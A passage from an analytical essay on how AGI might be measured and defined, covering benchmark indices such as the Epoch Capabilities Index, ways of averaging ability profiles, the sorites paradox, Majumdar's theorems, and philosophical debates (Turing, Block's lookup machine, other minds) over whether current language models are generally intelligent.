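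Zhu tested this by looking at the structure of the correlations. Before the analysis, Zhu decided to count a factor only if it was stronger than the factors that usually turn up in random data of the same size. Only one factor passed, so the economic benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own. Zhu also extracted three factors for comparison. The first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share to 59.6%, but with so few models, the true change could be anything from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

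The other test was to hide one economic benchmark at a time and predict its scores from the remaining eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Using three factors raised this to 81%, a small gain but probably not due to chance. The three factors therefore contained useful information that a single number left out, even though the structural test had found no second factor. Using three factors improved predictions with linear methods, which were the most accurate, but worsened them with methods based on decision trees.

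Zhu attributes the disagreement to the tests' different standards. A second factor has to be fairly strong to stand out among 96 entries, but a much weaker one can still improve predictions slightly. A single factor therefore seems to account for most, but not all, of the differences between current models.

That doesn't settle whether one ability causes the scores. The plain average predicted them well, and nobody thinks an average causes anything. The first of the three factors did far worse on its own, accounting for only 11% of the variation, though it was never meant to work without the other two. Someone who just wants to predict how a model will do on the next benchmark may not need to decide whether general ability exists.

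### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a single scale that Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses the item response formula, but for whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

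The slope determines how wide a range of models a benchmark can tell apart. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI takes scores from its own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end are little help in measuring a model's ability. A program then estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty and slope together, without using release dates or computing power. Epoch AI stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

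This method can compare models that have never taken the same test. An early language model would score zero on research-level mathematics, and a recent one would get nearly everything right on an old test of common sense, so neither test could show how far apart they are. Models from the years between have taken overlapping sets of tests, which link the early model's scores to the recent one's. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, a little under a fifth of the possible combinations.

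The index summarizes benchmark scores on a scale where Epoch AI set GPT-5 at 150. It can also be used to make predictions that could fail, such as that a model at 160 will usually beat GPT-5 on a benchmark that neither has taken. Ho and colleagues found that their estimates reproduced scores fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The estimates also closely followed a separate measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete. But both measures rise with each generation of models, so they would agree to some extent even if they measured different things.

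Some models don't fit a single scale. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall level predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, and some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe an AI model's capabilities, and that they used one for simplicity. They also point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count roughly twice as much, although the questions would be the same. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for software, mathematics and cybersecurity.

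Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because both aim to capture a broad ability, but cautions that its values are useful only for comparing models. It also warns that a very specialised model may get a low value despite being excellent in its own field, and that developers can raise a model's value by optimising for the benchmarks. The scale is anchored to two AI models, not to people or to a definition of AGI, so anyone using the index to date the arrival of AGI has to decide which value counts as AGI.

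Epoch AI says that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on its scale. That is true with the curve it chose, but an exponential version of the scale would fit the same scores and make later gains larger.

### Putting people on the scale

Epoch AI's index has no human score, but in 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to the scale Ho and colleagues built. It collected human results from published studies and treated each group of people as if it were another AI model. At first, average people scored above experts.

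The average people had mostly taken tests of common sense, which are easy for people and used to be hard for AI models. The formula estimated each test's difficulty largely from the AI models' results, so it gave people a lot of credit for passing these. The people with advanced training had mostly taken difficult technical tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, highly educated people from other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing.

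A fair comparison between people and machines requires what psychologists call measurement invariance. A person and a machine with the same ability must have the same chance of answering each question correctly. In the item response formula, each question must have the same a and b for both groups.

Suppose instead that a common-sense question has a difficulty of −2 for people and 2 for machines, and that a chemistry question has the reverse. If a is 1, and a person and a machine both have an ability of 0, the person has an 88% chance of answering the common-sense question correctly and a 12% chance on the chemistry question. The machine's chances are reversed. On a test with nine chemistry questions and one common-sense question, the machine would get about eight right and the person about two. With nine common-sense questions and one chemistry question, their scores would be swapped. Anyone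 who assumed that each question had a single difficulty would conclude from the first test that the machine was far more able, and from the second that the person was.

The lab tried to solve this problem by dropping eight of the 38 benchmarks, leaving mainly technical and scientific tests whose order of difficulty is roughly the same for people and machines. The groups then ranked in the expected order, with average people at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54, experts in the relevant field at 2.54, committees of experts at 2.97 and top performers at 4.53. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81.

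These positions are rough. Most groups had only two to four scores, from studies that gave people different amounts of time, pay and help. The level for top performers is based on two results of 90%, one by a leading player of an image-based benchmark called GeoBench and one by a mathematician who won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Missing scores had also contributed to the confused original ranking. When the lab kept all 38 benchmarks and filled some gaps with estimates, most expert groups moved back above average people, but average people still seemed to rank too high.

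Dropping benchmarks also changes what the scale measures. The lab limits its conclusions to technical and scientific test questions, and warns that a model at the experts' level can't necessarily do an expert's job. The benchmarks it set aside are ones people find easy, such as the original ARC-AGI puzzles and a test of physical intuition on which three volunteers got everything right. A scale that omits such tasks could place a model above every group of people without showing that it meets ARC Prize's practical criterion for AGI, which depends on those tasks.

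## Where the line is drawn

Better tests and larger samples of people could fix many of these problems. Suppose they fixed all of them, so that testers knew exactly how a system compared with a well-educated adult on each of ten abilities, where 1 means matching the adult and 0 means no ability. Suppose the system scored 1.0 on nine abilities and 0.1 on the tenth. More testing couldn't show whether it is AGI, because the testers would already know everything that tests could measure. Someone would still have to decide how to combine the ten scores and how high the result must be to count as AGI.

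### One profile, three averages

Suppose the threshold is 0.9. The most familiar way to combine the scores is the arithmetic mean, which adds them up and divides by ten:

(9 × 1.0 + 0.1) / 10 = 0.91

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root:

(1.0⁹ × 0.1)^(1/10) ≈ 0.79

The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals:

10 / (9 × 1/1.0 + 1/0.1) = 10/19 ≈ 0.53

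The system is AGI if people use the arithmetic mean, and it isn't if they use either of the others.

The choice of mean can also reverse the ranking of two systems. A system that scores 0.85 on all ten abilities averages 0.85 on all three means, so it ranks below the first system on the arithmetic mean and above it on the other two.

These averages differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness, which Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, calls compensability. One formula covers all three:

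M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The s's are the n scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, letting p approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and setting p to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p decreases toward negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, which is 0.1 for the first system.

Facts about how abilities work together can support one rule for combining scores over another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. A lawyer who couldn't form new memories would struggle with a case that lasted for months, however well she reasoned, which favours a rule that penalises low scores. But people with poor memories keep notebooks, and developers do something similar when they give a model that can't remember earlier sessions the whole record of a project to reread. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds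 "capability contortions" and object that this one is expensive and fails on work that needs weeks of accumulated context. If it became cheap and reliable, the weakness would matter less, and the arithmetic mean would be a better guide to what the system could do.

Facts like these won't determine a single value of p, though, because jobs require different abilities. A surgeon needs far more spatial ability than a translator. The word "general" doesn't specify which jobs should count most.

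Some rules don't use an average. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes a test by Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who listed ten very different tasks and proposed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. If we applied that rule to the ten abilities, with a pass mark of 0.9 on each, the first system would qualify with nine passes, while the system that scores 0.85 on everything would get none.

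Someone also has to decide which system's abilities belong in the profile. Around the time it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and that Astra formalised and verified it. The proof is therefore evidence only of Astra's ability to formalise and verify, unless people treat a company's models as one system.

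### How the AGI Score adds up

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean for their AGI Score, since each ability adds up to 10 points. They published these scores in October 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
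| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models are now old, but researchers still use the figures. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) took its scores for a leading model from this table.

The points for each ability come from narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for working out what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for discovering a hidden sorting rule from feedback. GPT-5 got full marks on three of these, half marks for induction, and no points for discovering the hidden rule. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give some examples, but don't provide a fixed set of questions. They expect people to grade systems themselves and sometimes to reach different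 totals.

Fourati recalculated the totals with other averages. GPT-5's score fell from 58% (one percentage point above the published total) to 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. GPT-4's fell from 27% to 0% with both.

A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for storing memories should make its mean zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing zeros with one in a million. If he had used one in a thousand, GPT-5 would have scored about 31%. Nobody could tell those two levels of memory apart in practice, so the 16% depends mostly on a number he chose for convenience.

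Fourati's preferred measure averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24%. He supports it by noting that GPT-5 scored 10% or 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, depending on the version, which is much closer to 24% than to 58%. This support is weak because the two percentages measure different things on different scales, and a different range for p would have produced a different number. His recommendation to publish the whole curve is more persuasive, because readers can then see how quickly a system's score falls as the rule gets stricter.

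The weights matter even if everyone accepts the arithmetic mean. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system scoring 90% for speed gets 9 points towards AGI even if it can't remember anything from one session to the next. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a rival score for generality that gives half the weight to sensing and movement:

G = 0.5 × (average cognitive score) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

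A system with no body and a perfect mind would score 50% on this measure but 100% on the AGI Score. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. They also accept that other weights could be reasonable.

Setting the threshold at 100% avoids most of this trouble. No ability can score above 100%, so an average reaches 100% only when every ability does. This is true for any of these means and any weighting of the ten abilities, as long as each has some weight.

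The drawback is that 100% is a very high bar. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list. Many well-educated adults would presumably fall short, and so would a system that matched one of them exactly. If we lowered the bar to 90% to let such a system qualify, we would again have to choose an average. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for storing memories. They say it would have a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

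### The heap paradox

Choosing a number raises an older problem. One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems to follow that a million grains aren't a heap either. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for "heap". Dinis (2017), in *Old and new approaches to the Sorites paradox*, explains that people can make the same argument with any word vague enough to still apply after a small change, such as "tall", "bald" or "rich".

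"AGI" is a vague term. A system that can do only one task isn't AGI, and learning one more task never seems to turn a system that isn't AGI into one that is. It would follow that no system could be AGI, even if it could do everything people can. If we start instead with a system that can do everything people can and take away one task at a time, the same reasoning implies that a pocket calculator is AGI. Something must be wrong with the assumption that one task never makes the difference, but philosophers disagree about what.

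Epistemicism, whose best-known defender is Timothy Williamson, holds that that step is false. On this view, a heap begins at an exact number of grains, but nobody can find out what the number is. *The Language of Generalization* (2016) describes a similar position, on which objective criteria determine whether a vague statement is true. If this is right, there was or will be a first AGI, and it may already have arrived unnoticed. Further research might narrow down the date but could never identify the exact system.

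It is hard to see why any particular number of grains would be the minimum for a heap. Williamson argues that people's use of the word fixes the line in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. This is easier to accept for "heap" than for "AGI", because people who say "AGI" often have different quantities in mind, such as economic output or learning efficiency. Their usage may not even settle which quantity the line applies to.

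On another view, a few grains are clearly not a heap and a lorryload clearly is, but there is no fact to discover about the cases in between. Kit Fine developed a version in which a vague statement is true if it is true on every reasonable way of drawing the line. Suppose the reasonable ways of defining AGI are the three averages, each with a threshold of 0.9. Then a system that scores 1.0 on everything is AGI, and GPT-5 isn't. The system with nine perfect scores and one of 0.1 is borderline, because it qualifies on only one of the three averages.

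On this view, "Some system was the first AGI" can be true, because each way of drawing the line makes some system the first. But it may not be true of any particular system that it was the first. If so, there is no exact moment of crossing to miss. People could still miss a larger change, for instance if a company secretly built a system that was AGI on every reasonable definition.

The borderline region doesn't seem to have sharp edges either, so the same problem arises when we ask where it begins. Some philosophers respond by changing the logic. *Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation* (2020) treats the paradox as a sign that most natural concepts have fuzzy boundaries, which crisp models represent badly.

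A third approach is to set a line by convention. "Drunk" is as vague as "heap", so the law in many countries sets a limit for alcohol in a driver's blood. A driver goes over the limit at a definite moment, usually without noticing, and a blood test can show it afterwards. If people adopted a test for AGI with a pass mark, a system could likewise reach that mark without anyone knowing until somebody ran the test. They could also apply the test to older systems and find that one would have passed. Its users at the time wouldn't have missed anything, though, because the pass mark didn't exist yet.

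Some conventions are better than others. A blood alcohol limit ten times higher than the usual one would be useless, because that much alcohol would kill most drivers. Lawmakers can choose a sensible limit based on how alcohol affects the risk of a crash, and people could choose a line for AGI based on what matters for a particular purpose. But the legal limit still doesn't settle whether a driver just under it is drunk in the ordinary sense.

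The last two views fit together well. "AGI" in everyday use probably has real borderline cases, but people can still draw a sharp line through them when they need one, which they often don't. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) points out that biologists study viruses even though they have no crisp definition of life.

AGI could also arrive abruptly, even though its boundary is vague. The paradox depends on tiny steps, but companies often release models in large ones, such as the jump of more than 50 points on ARC-AGI-3 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A big enough jump could take the public from a system that clearly isn't AGI to one that clearly is in a single day. Inside the company, the change would look more gradual because a model improves bit by bit during training.

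### One claim, six definitions

In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said much the same of Astra. AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition, test or threshold.

Aguilera Briones developed the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI), a procedure for examining statements of this kind. The paper applies several families of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones reconstructed this claim from public arguments between 2023 and 2025, rather than taking it from any one person, and judged it on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

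| What the definition counts | Is the claim established? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | It can be | Depends on accepting the chosen tasks as broad enough |
| Economic substitution | Undecided | Needs evidence that AI can replace workers across most jobs |
| DeepMind's levels | No | The levels placed leading models at "Emerging" |
| Profile of human abilities | No | The models had severe gaps, especially in long-term memory |
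| Efficiency of learning | No | The best 2025 competition entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Nothing, because no single definition will do | No answer | The choice of definition is a matter of values |

Aguilera Briones traces much of the claim's appeal to a mismatch between how demanding "a well-educated adult" sounds as a standard and what the claim requires. Matching such an adult across the whole range of mental abilities would be demanding, but the claim requires only that the system outperform the adult on many separate tasks, which the person making the claim can choose. A system could beat graduates at a hundred kinds of written exam and still be unable to remember what they told it yesterday.

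The framework also grades the definitions as low, partial or high on five criteria. Aguilera Briones asks whether a definition leads to a test that competent people could apply, whether it requires breadth, whether it is clear about autonomy, whether it specifies a standard of comparison, and whether its meaning stays the same over time. The definitions based on ability profile and efficiency of learning get the best grades, with three highs and two partials each. The one based on task performance gets the worst, with one partial and four lows. Aguilera Briones doesn't add the grades up, because a total would hide the differences the framework is meant to expose. A separate audit covers who writes and certifies each definition.

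Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the claim and assigned the grades. Nobody has checked whether other people using the same rules would assign the same grades. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and calls the result a plausibility argument, not an empirical validation. The mismatch remained when the definitions were regrouped, but Aguilera Briones designed that check too.

This weakness affects the grades much more than the verdicts. Rating DeepMind's framework "high" for breadth takes judgement, but anyone can confirm that GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories and so fails a definition that requires full marks on every ability.

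Some of the verdicts can also change as systems improve, even if the definitions stay the same. According to AGI Society, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize doesn't accept a near-perfect score on that benchmark as proof of AGI, but the case for answering "no" on efficiency of learning is now much weaker than it was in 2025.

If systems kept improving at everything, the definitions that determine whether a system is AGI might eventually all give the same answer. They already all exclude pocket calculators, and they would probably all include a system that surpassed people at every mental task and did most of their jobs. The choice of definition matters most for systems between those extremes, including the leading models of 2026.

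### Majumdar's theorems

Angshul Majumdar argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that these difficulties are mathematical and that no amount of progress will remove them. Majumdar defines AGI by nine conditions, including breadth, transfer of learning between tasks, robustness and good calibration (knowing how likely one is to be right). The condition for breadth is

P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here τ is a task drawn at random from the task distribution μ, and Π is system A's score on that task within a budget B. If θ is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the system must score at least 0.7 on at least 90% of tasks, weighted by μ.

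One theorem establishes that the same system can be AGI under one task distribution and not under another. The proof uses a task the system does well and a task it does badly, and puts all the weight on one or the other. The proof is correct, but neither distribution is a fair sample of what people do. The theorem doesn't show that the system's classification would change between two sensible distributions.

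Another of Majumdar's results helps to show when it would. For a finite list of tasks, the lowest average score that any choice of weights can produce is the system's score on its worst task:

min over μ of E[Π] = min over τ of Π(τ, A; B)

A critic who may choose the weights can therefore reduce the arithmetic mean to a system's lowest single score. Majumdar concludes that no system can count as AGI independently of the distribution. This is true of a system that scores below the threshold on some tasks, but one that scores above it on every task in the list would pass under any weighting. For any realistic list that condition is extremely demanding, and people wouldn't meet it either.

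Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the task distribution can stop a system from being AGI. The size of a change is its total variation, the most it alters the probability of any set of tasks. For instance, moving 5% of the weight from coding to nursing is a change of 0.05. The theorem covers only changes larger than δ, the failure rate the definition allows, so the claim doesn't follow from it.

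Suppose the definition allows failure on 10% of tasks and a system fails on 4%. A change of size ε can raise the failure rate by at most ε, so no change smaller than 0.06 can push the system over the limit. The same bound applies to average scores between 0 and 1:

|E_μ[Π] − E_μ′[Π]| ≤ ε

Moving weight ε between tasks lowers a system's average score by at most ε, which happens when the weight moves from tasks where the system scores 1 to tasks where it scores 0. A system with an average of 0.93 will therefore stay above 0.9 after any change of 0.02. A tiny change can move a system across the line only if its average is already almost exactly on it.

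A better argument for fragility is that a change that looks small to people can be very large by this measure. If someone rewords every question on a test, the old and new versions share no questions, so the total variation is 1, the maximum, and the bound guarantees nothing. Moving from exam questions to office work can be just as large a change.

Another theorem is meant to show that no system can be robust if a disturbance, such as noise in the input, lowers its performance on any share of tasks, however small. The proof works only if the definition of robustness allows no exceptions. If a disturbance harms performance on 1% of tasks and the definition allows harm on 5%, the system meets the condition for robustness, although the theorem implies that it can't.

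Majumdar also includes a standard result about learning from practice tasks:

|E[average on all tasks − average on practice tasks]| ≤ √(2I/n)

Here n is the number of practice tasks and I is how much information the system has kept about them, measured in nats. If it practised on 10,000 tasks and kept 50 nats, the expected gap is at most √(100/10,000) = 0.1. A smaller I makes the possible gap smaller, because a system that has memorised little about its practice tasks can't owe much of its score to memorising them. Majumdar draws the opposite conclusion from the result, that when I is small, success in practice can't reliably show that learning will transfer.

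Majumdar's best-known conclusion is that no computable procedure can certify AGI. It relies on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. According to the theorem, if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can judge correctly for every program whether it has that property. Part of the difficulty is that some programs run for ever, and no general method can identify all of them. Majumdar infers that an AI system couldn't reliably certify that it, or an improved successor, was AGI.

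Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't prevent anyone from working out what a particular program does. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop, but any programmer can see that a program that counts to ten and then quits will stop.

Majumdar's systems also work within fixed budgets, which makes Rice's theorem harder to apply. If a budget limits the number of steps on each task and the list of tasks is finite, a tester can run the system on every task and stop it at the limit. The test might take too long to be practical, but it would finish. The proof nevertheless applies the theorem as if the systems could be any programs.

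In practice, testers would sample tasks at random from the chosen distribution. Suppose the system fails 12 of 300, or 4%. The 95% interval for its true failure rate extends to about 7%, well below a limit of 10%. The testers have good evidence that the system meets the condition for breadth on that distribution. Another AI system could collect the same kind of evidence about its successor.

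## The argument that AGI is the best explanation of the evidence

Four academics at the University of California San Diego argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) that current language models are generally intelligent. They think people can know AGI has arrived without a decisive test or an exact threshold. Their comment appeared in *Nature* in February, seven months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

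People who infer AGI from the evidence use what philosophers call inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Someone who finds droppings and a gnawed cereal box in her kitchen reasons the same way when she concludes that she has mice. She hasn't seen a mouse, but mice explain what she has seen better than anything else does.

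### Judging machines as we judge people

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. They look for breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance in each. According to Johnson, who wrote the university's account of the comment, they don't require a system to be perfect or to master every subject, since no person meets either standard. Nor do they require it to work like a human brain or to surpass people.

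They then consider how people judge each other. We infer that a colleague understands her work from her conversation and the problems she solves, without looking inside her head. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues think the same standard should apply to machines, so if a model behaves in ways that would convince us that a person was generally intelligent, we should conclude that the model is too.

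Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires literacy and adequate conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. Chen and colleagues say that leading models had already reached both tiers. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, but they don't consider it necessary for general intelligence because hardly any people would reach it.

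They set borderline cases aside. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes them as saying that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary" but that people can recognise clear cases without one. Humans clearly have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't. This approach is reasonable for a vague word, but it helps only with things that closely resemble a clear case. People who agree that an armchair is a chair and a table isn't may still disagree about a beanbag. Current models resemble people in the variety of problems they solve, but they also resemble calculators in being far better at some things than at others.

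Chen and colleagues add that we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence". That is true, but a little evidence about a person supports a broad conclusion because we know which human abilities go together. Someone who can solve olympiad problems can almost certainly remember what happened yesterday. The same inference would have failed for GPT-5, which Hendrycks and colleagues gave full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories.

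### Turing and other people's minds

The comparison with people goes back to Alan Turing. In 1950 he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A critic had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of what it thought and felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that another person thinks, because nobody can feel another person's thinking. People usually avoid the argument by politely assuming that everyone thinks.

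Turing also suggested how an examiner might tell understanding from parroting. Suppose a machine wrote a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner could ask why it didn't choose a winter's day, then question its answer. If the machine kept answering well, Turing expected the critic to stop calling it an easy contrivance.

His reply to the critic relies on the problem of other minds, which is how anyone knows that other people have thoughts and feelings. John Stuart Mill argued by analogy in 1865 that other people probably have feelings because they have bodies like mine and behave as I do when I have feelings. Critics objected that Mill was generalising from a single case and that nobody could check his conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, inference to the best explanation is now a widely accepted alternative. Robert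 Pargetter argued in 1984 that other people's minds are a much more plausible explanation of their behaviour than God working them like puppets.

Pargetter's argument can extend to creatures that differ from us, as Chen and colleagues need it to. But Alec Hyslop thinks any good argument for other minds has to begin from one's own case. He points out that similar effects can have different causes, so similar behaviour doesn't establish a similar mind. He relies instead on the principle that similar causes have similar effects. Other people's bodies work like mine, so they presumably produce thoughts as mine does. That argument gives us no reason to think a language model has a mind, however well it talks, because its inner workings aren't like ours.

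The problem of other minds is harder than the problem of AGI because we can't feel what another person feels, whereas we can at least partly check a claim about ability by setting new tasks. An argument that models have general ability could therefore succeed without showing that they have any feelings.

Some philosophers deny that we need an inference. *Our Knowledge of Other Minds* describes one view on which a person can see someone else's pain as directly as she can see a tree. If so, perhaps people can also see intelligence in a conversation. But they sometimes think they see it where there is none. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when she thought of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the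 room so that she could talk to it in private.

### A machine with the intelligence of a toaster

Anyone who tested Weizenbaum's program soon found its limits. But in 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that no interrogator could distinguish from a person.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block asks us to imagine programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies all make sense. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so much in an hour. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine picks at random a listed conversation that begins with A and prints its next sentence, B. The interrogator replies with C, and the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B, C and prints the sentence that follows. This continues until the hour is up.

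This machine would reply sensibly to anything the interrogator might type, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant moves are not evidence that he is brilliant himself.

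Block thinks a mind can be intelligent without working like ours. He would accept intelligent Martians whose brains processed information quite differently. He thinks his machine isn't intelligent because it only looks things up.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build it. Block assumes, somewhat arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then

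(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. If someone defines intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly, then one conceivable machine with that capacity and no intelligence is enough to refute the definition.

That reply works against a definition, but it is much weaker against an inference to the best explanation, because sensible conversation can be strong evidence of intelligence without guaranteeing it. When a colleague talks sense for an hour, we needn't seriously consider that she might be consulting a table with 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries.

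Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, rejects Block's verdict on the machine, arguing that what happens between a brain's inputs and outputs makes no difference to whether it can think. On such views, even a body controlled by a giant set of spreadsheets would have a mind if the spreadsheets linked inputs to outputs as a brain does. *Behaviorism and psychologism* proposes a different reply to Block, that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

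Whether Block's machine counts as AGI depends on the definition. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, so a lookup table that covered every task well enough would count. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. A lookup table learns nothing, so it has no intelligence by his definition.

In practice, the rival explanation to take seriously is that a model has memorised the answers to many questions, as Block's machine does on a much larger scale, and handles the rest with shortcuts that often work. Such a model would do well on familiar tests and badly on unfamiliar work. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that research on the insides of language models makes it increasingly hard to see them as real-world versions of Block's machine. A contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a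 discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, gives the example of induction heads, small mechanisms that let a model spot a pattern earlier in a text and continue it, even if the pattern is new to the model. Such findings count against pure memorisation, but they don't show that a model has enough of these mechanisms, working together well enough, to be generally intelligent.

### Does it matter how people made the system?

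The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, agrees that people infer intelligence from behaviour by looking for the best explanation. But he objects that such an inference must consider everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If she learned that many people had been making things that look like fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, when a person answers a hard question, we know that a human brain produced the answer, and perhaps that she didn't have her phone. When a language model answers, we know that a large team of engineers built it and that it never grew up or went to school. Maudlin concludes that treating the two cases differently is good reasoning, not prejudice.

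He is right that background knowledge matters, and this undermines the simple demand to apply the same standard to people and machines. But a shopper who hears about fake fruit should cut her apple open rather than conclude that it is fake. Knowing how engineers made a model also weakens some evidence more than other evidence. Developers train models on a huge amount of human writing, so we would expect fluent conversation whether or not a model had general ability. That training alone wouldn't lead us to expect a solution to a problem that no person had ever solved.

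Another reader asked Maudlin whether he would ever call a system intelligent based on its output alone. He said no, because of the look-up table, and added that language models prove an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being bigger than the visible universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

Vannacci (2026) makes a related objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes that we judge by their outputs. Vannacci thinks only people are black boxes. Nobody fully understands how human minds work, and we got the concept of intelligence from them, but engineers designed language models to predict the next piece of text by statistical optimisation. He says this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to add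 intelligence to the explanation. In his view, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour to establish AGI.

This standard is too strict. A computer's program and hardware always account for what it does, as long as nothing interferes with it, so no computer could ever meet the standard, although Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle. Applied to people, the standard would also imply that nobody had ever been intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of brain cells. We would instead say that they had found out how intelligence works. Likewise, a chess computer can be good at chess even if we can fully explain what its circuits do.

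Text prediction is also a poor explanation of what current models can do, because it describes much weaker models equally well and so can't explain why newer ones succeed where those failed. Bergen, one of the four academics, says that people have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Vannacci partly concedes this when he says the models' complexity makes it hard to retrace how they reach an answer. But he and Maudlin have a good point about the comparison with people. When a person reasons well, we have few other explanations to consider, whereas a model's training suggests several.

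### Objections to the question

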